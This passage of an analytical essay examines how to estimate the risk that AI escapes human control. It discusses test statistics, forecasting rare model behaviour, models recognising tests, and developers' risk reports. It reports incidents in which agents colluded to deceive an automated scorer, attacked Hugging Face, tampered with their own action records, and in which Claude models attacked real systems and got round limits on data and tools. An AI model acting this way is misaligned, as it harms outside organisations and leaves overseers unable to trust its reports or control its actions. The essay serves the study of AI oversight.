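or one in 100,000. These figures are invented, and they could be much too low if the links tend to go together. A model that is capable enough to carry out a harmful plan may also be capable enough to hide it and to resist correction. If this raises the second and third probabilities to 50% and the last to 10%, the result is 1 in 400, which is 250 times higher.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue for testing intermediate steps because nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. They suggest measuring how often overseers detect a specified dangerous behaviour while an effective response is still possible, how often they then stop it, and how often people recover from a specified disruption. Each step needs its own evidence, so a test in which a model misbehaves does not show that people would fail to stop it.

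| Link | What would count against it | Why some doubt would remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model has harmful aims or habits | Auditors find none, using methods that reliably find faults researchers have planted | Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones |
| It acts on them | Agents ignore realistic opportunities to misbehave, even when misbehaving would help them finish a task | The agents may recognise the test |
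| Oversight misses it | Monitors catch nearly all the harmful actions that testers stage, early enough to stop them | A more capable model may do something the testers didn't think of |
| Nobody can reverse the damage | Teams regain control in drills and restore what they lost | A drill is much smaller than a catastrophe |

These results could change the estimated probability a great deal, though none would reduce it to zero. If monitors missed 1% of harmful actions instead of 10%, the estimate would fall from one in 100,000 to one in a million.

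The four links describe only one route to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki also consider a future in which people gradually hand so much authority to AI that they permanently lose control of their own affairs. In that case, there might be no single harmful action for a monitor to catch.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Engineers faced a similar problem with software for passenger aircraft, which is supposed to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that nobody could confirm such a rate by testing. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. By the rule of three, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure to be 95% confident that the software met the standard. Even with 10,000 copies running at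 once, the test would take about 34 years.

AI developers have an advantage in collecting test hours because they can run many copies of a model at once. A million copies would collect three billion hours in about four months. But those hours are good evidence only if the tests resemble real use and the copies would not all fail for the same reason. Companies also release new models every few months, and each new model starts without a record of its own.

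Backup systems have the same problem. Suppose three programs do the same job and each fails once in 1,000 hours. If they fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Engineers can check each program's failure rate within months, but confirming that the failures are independent enough to support the billion-hour figure would take as long as testing the whole system for that figure directly. The same is true of AI monitors, and monitors built from similar models may well make the same mistakes.

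In the same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* how little a perfect record can justify by itself. Suppose we start with no idea of a system's failure rate and treat every possible rate as equally likely. If it then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another s hours without failing is

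t ÷ (t + s)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. If a developer tests a model on 100,000 tasks without a disaster and customers then give it a billion similar tasks, the probability of no disaster during those billion tasks is about 1 in 10,000.

That starting assumption is very pessimistic because it gives a lot of weight to high failure rates. A developer who understands how a system works can reasonably start with more confidence. But most of the developer's confidence in a very low failure rate must then come from that understanding rather than from the tests.

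### Extrapolating from a small sample

Developers can learn more from the same number of tests if they measure how close a model comes to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a method, developed mainly at Anthropic, for predicting behaviour that never appears in a test.

An ordinary test gives a model each prompt once and records whether the answer was bad. A prompt that produces a bad answer one time in 10,000 will almost always look safe in such a test. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a bad answer to each prompt, either by sampling many answers or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. They then look at the prompts with the highest probabilities. The highest probability is usually greater in a larger set of prompts, and the increase tends to follow a regular pattern.

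Let Q(n) be the probability of a bad answer that only one prompt in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants. Researchers estimate both from the ten riskiest prompts in their test, then use the formula for much larger values of n. In an invented example, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces −log Q(n) by a quarter:

| Number of prompts | Expected probability of a bad answer to the riskiest prompt |
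|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably see no bad answers, but could predict that some of the next 100,000 prompts would be over 400 times as risky as the riskiest one tested.

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts against larger sets of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000 requests for dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the set sizes they tried, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, those outside that range must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler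 statistical method.

They also tested behaviour closer to loss of control. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave a model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most useful when the model has not yet preferred the bad choice in any test, but their advantage was smaller in those cases, with an error of 14 points compared with 18 for the simpler method.

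The method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same mixture as those in the test, but people trying to make a model misbehave will change their prompts when they fail, and ordinary users find new uses for it. The largest sets of prompts in the study were also at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while companies handle billions of prompts a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) develops a related method to calculate the chance that at least one future prompt will exceed a chosen level of risk, but that method also assumes that future prompts will resemble past ones.

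A more serious problem for estimating loss-of-control risk is that a model's behaviour might change abruptly. Suppose a model behaves well unless it has access to a company's main servers and nobody is watching. If no test includes that situation, a curve fitted to the ten riskiest prompts can't predict what the model will do in it.

### When a model recognises the test

A model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose we have a 5% credence that a model has harmful aims. A safe model always passes our test. A harmful one always passes if it recognises the test and fails half the time if it doesn't. The table shows what our credence should be after the model passes, assuming the results of separate tests are independent.

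| How often a harmful model recognises a test | After passing one test | After passing ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.6% | 0.005% |
| 90% of the time | 4.8% | 3.1% |

Ten passed tests are almost conclusive evidence that a model is not harmful if harmful models rarely recognise tests, but very little evidence if they usually do. Researchers therefore need to know how often harmful models recognise tests before they can judge how much evidence a good result provides.

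Training can also make a good test result less informative. Anthropic has reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests, but a model could improve on a test by learning what to do in that particular story. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained an older version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, directly on cases like those in a test. Its score on that test improved, but its results in separate audits did not.

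Other kinds of training carried over better. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and the model's own misbehaviour in a test with fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about well-behaved AI and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. So a good test result is stronger evidence when the training looked very different from the test, though it still only covers situations that someone thought to test.

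### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an incident involving OpenAI's agents produced a large amount of evidence that nobody had planned to collect. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

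METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers, invited by OpenAI, found in six days at its offices. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to break into with the specified flaw. On 8 July an agent assigned one of these targets posted a request for help that other agents could read. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but within a few hours more than 50 were exchanging messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

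The agents soon worked out how to calculate the hidden codes without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and reject any code they had obtained in the wrong way. They organised large projects to deceive this scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

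METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but treated it as useful to the group. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, which doesn't fit the explanation that each agent was only trying to raise its own score. METR also found that some agents had tampered with parts of the records of their own actions.

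OpenAI had already had a warning on 4 July, when earlier agents caused an outage. The company paused some of its tests, investigated, and deleted the messages those agents had left. It began restarting experiments on 7 July, and agents were communicating again the next day. The attack slowed on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

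The investigation had important limits. METR's researchers had about 1,300 very long records to examine, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They found mistakes in these agents' work and could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived them. METR's agreement with OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents in the attack would have done something worse, and an intrusion into OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

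### Incidents involving Claude

Anthropic's models also attacked real systems during tests. In four cases, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the test had a real connection. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner caused this.

Claude might be excused if it took the targets to be imaginary. To test this, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the systems were real, and gave the edited record to Claude Mythos 5. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic added that Claude had not worked with other agents or hidden its actions, and that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks it to carry out a cyberattack.

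The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. If the true rate of such runs had been 1%, the chance of nine or more would have been less than one in a billion. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is roughly 10% to 36%.

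Rates measured across all of a model's work are much lower. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that automatic monitors found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses and being clearly dishonest in fewer than 0.0002%. These figures don't contradict the nine runs in 43, because most responses give a model no reason or opportunity to misbehave. Even a rate of 0.0002% would mean 2,000 dishonest responses per billion, and the monitors may have missed others.

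On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported some milder cases, including some from its internal use of Claude rather than from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and working around limits on data and on its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the earlier attacks. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal tests.

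### What the incidents refute, support and leave open

| Claim | Effect of the incidents |
|---|---|
| AI agents attack outsiders' systems only if a person tells them to | Refuted |
| Agents that a developer runs separately will not organise themselves to break rules | Refuted |
| Models do such things only because they take the situation to be unreal | Weakened |
| Present training methods can produce seriously harmful habits | Supported |
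| Developers can overlook harmful actions for months | Supported |
| Models have a hidden, lasting aim to gain power | Left open |
| People could not stop a capable AI that resisted them | Left open |

Direct evidence now supports the first two links in the chain, at least for harm on this scale. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the attacks by Anthropic's models partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. OpenAI's agents likewise seem to have been pursuing success on a test. Harmful habits like these can cause damage without any hidden plan.

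It would still be a mistake to set the first two probabilities in the calculation to 100%. They are the probabilities that a model has aims or habits that could lead to a catastrophe, and that it acts on them. An agent that will break into a company to pass a test might refuse to do something that would obviously kill people. METR's investigation did not cover whether such an agent would refuse.

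The evidence on oversight is worse than developers would have hoped. One of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 records but left out a group of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records. Automatic checks selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

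That is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is not a severe test of the search. A method that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic could test it much better by adding a few hundred staged incidents to the records and counting how many the search finds. Claude may also overlook faults in other versions of Claude, just as GPT-5.6 Sol might have done for METR.

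On the last link, the incidents show only that people regained control in these cases. Hugging Face could shut the agents out, but METR found no sign that the agents were mainly trying to survive or spread. *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* describes METR's conclusion, reached before the attack, that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start small operations without permission but could not make the operations robust against serious efforts to shut them down. The July attack supports the first part of that conclusion but was not a hard test of the second.

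People with opposing views of AI can still draw opposite conclusions from the break-in. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such events systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The logs would be especially useful if they also recorded how often agents could have misbehaved but didn't.

### What "very low" risk means

Some developers now publish their own assessments of loss-of-control risk. These resemble safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use. In a pilot report on its summer 2025 models, Anthropic (2025) assessed "sabotage risk", meaning the risk that a model's own actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excluded harm that people cause on purpose. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) summarises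 the report's conclusion as "very low but not negligible".

Like other warnings that give no number, that phrase could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. But it does rule out treating the risk as zero, so Anthropic was not using small-probability discounting.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. The change shows that the company has become more worried, but outsiders can't check afterwards how accurate either rating was.

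The argument behind the new rating is more useful, because it consists of separate claims that people can challenge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
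4. The expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some situations is low.
5. Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. They are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from the kind in claim 3.
7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately made a model misaligned is low.

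Risk estimates based on claims 3 and 6 can depend heavily on what "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" mean. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the probability that a model has this kind of misalignment and that the safeguards would fail to prevent a resulting catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%, which is 80 times Buffon's threshold. The risk of catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also have to attempt something catastrophic and be able to do it. These numbers are only illustrative, but they are consistent with the ordinary meanings of the words.

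Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence for claim 3: its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the details of how it trained the present models, and the results of its alignment tests. However, if models recognised tests, both the earlier models' record and the new results could look better than they should. In an earlier report, Anthropic also argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to past models for experience with them to be relevant. That argument weakens with each large jump in ability.

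Anthropic lists the main ways its assessment could be wrong. Models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, their abilities or habits might change suddenly as they get larger, they might recognise tests more often, or they might have faults that appear only in rare situations and do more harm than expected. The list is helpful, but it would be more helpful if Anthropic also named, for each item, a result that would require it to change its rating.

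Claim 1 would fail if a model showed an important ability in real work after appearing to lack it in tests. Claim 3 would be seriously weakened if a model that had passed the alignment tests turned out to pursue a harmful aim in many different settings. Claim 5 would fail if monitors regularly missed staged attempts to cause serious harm. A long period without a catastrophe would be much weaker evidence for any of these claims than such results would be against them.

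### Outside reviews

A developer has an interest in finding its own models safe, so it matters who checks its argument. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the company had generally presented its evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in places. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR was also concerned that the model's ability to recognise tests might weaken the results.

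Reviewers can check only what a company shows them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with only a report to read can find gaps in its argument, but they can't discover that a monitoring system works less well than the company believes.

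METR had much more access, including to extensive private data, when it reviewed a different part of the same report, on the danger that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can manage. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

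The disagreement matters because the models now score close to the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of research tasks, so those tests no longer measure this ability well. Anthropic had also revised the threshold since its previous report, perhaps for good reasons, but a warning is useful only if the company and its reviewers can agree on whether a model has triggered it.
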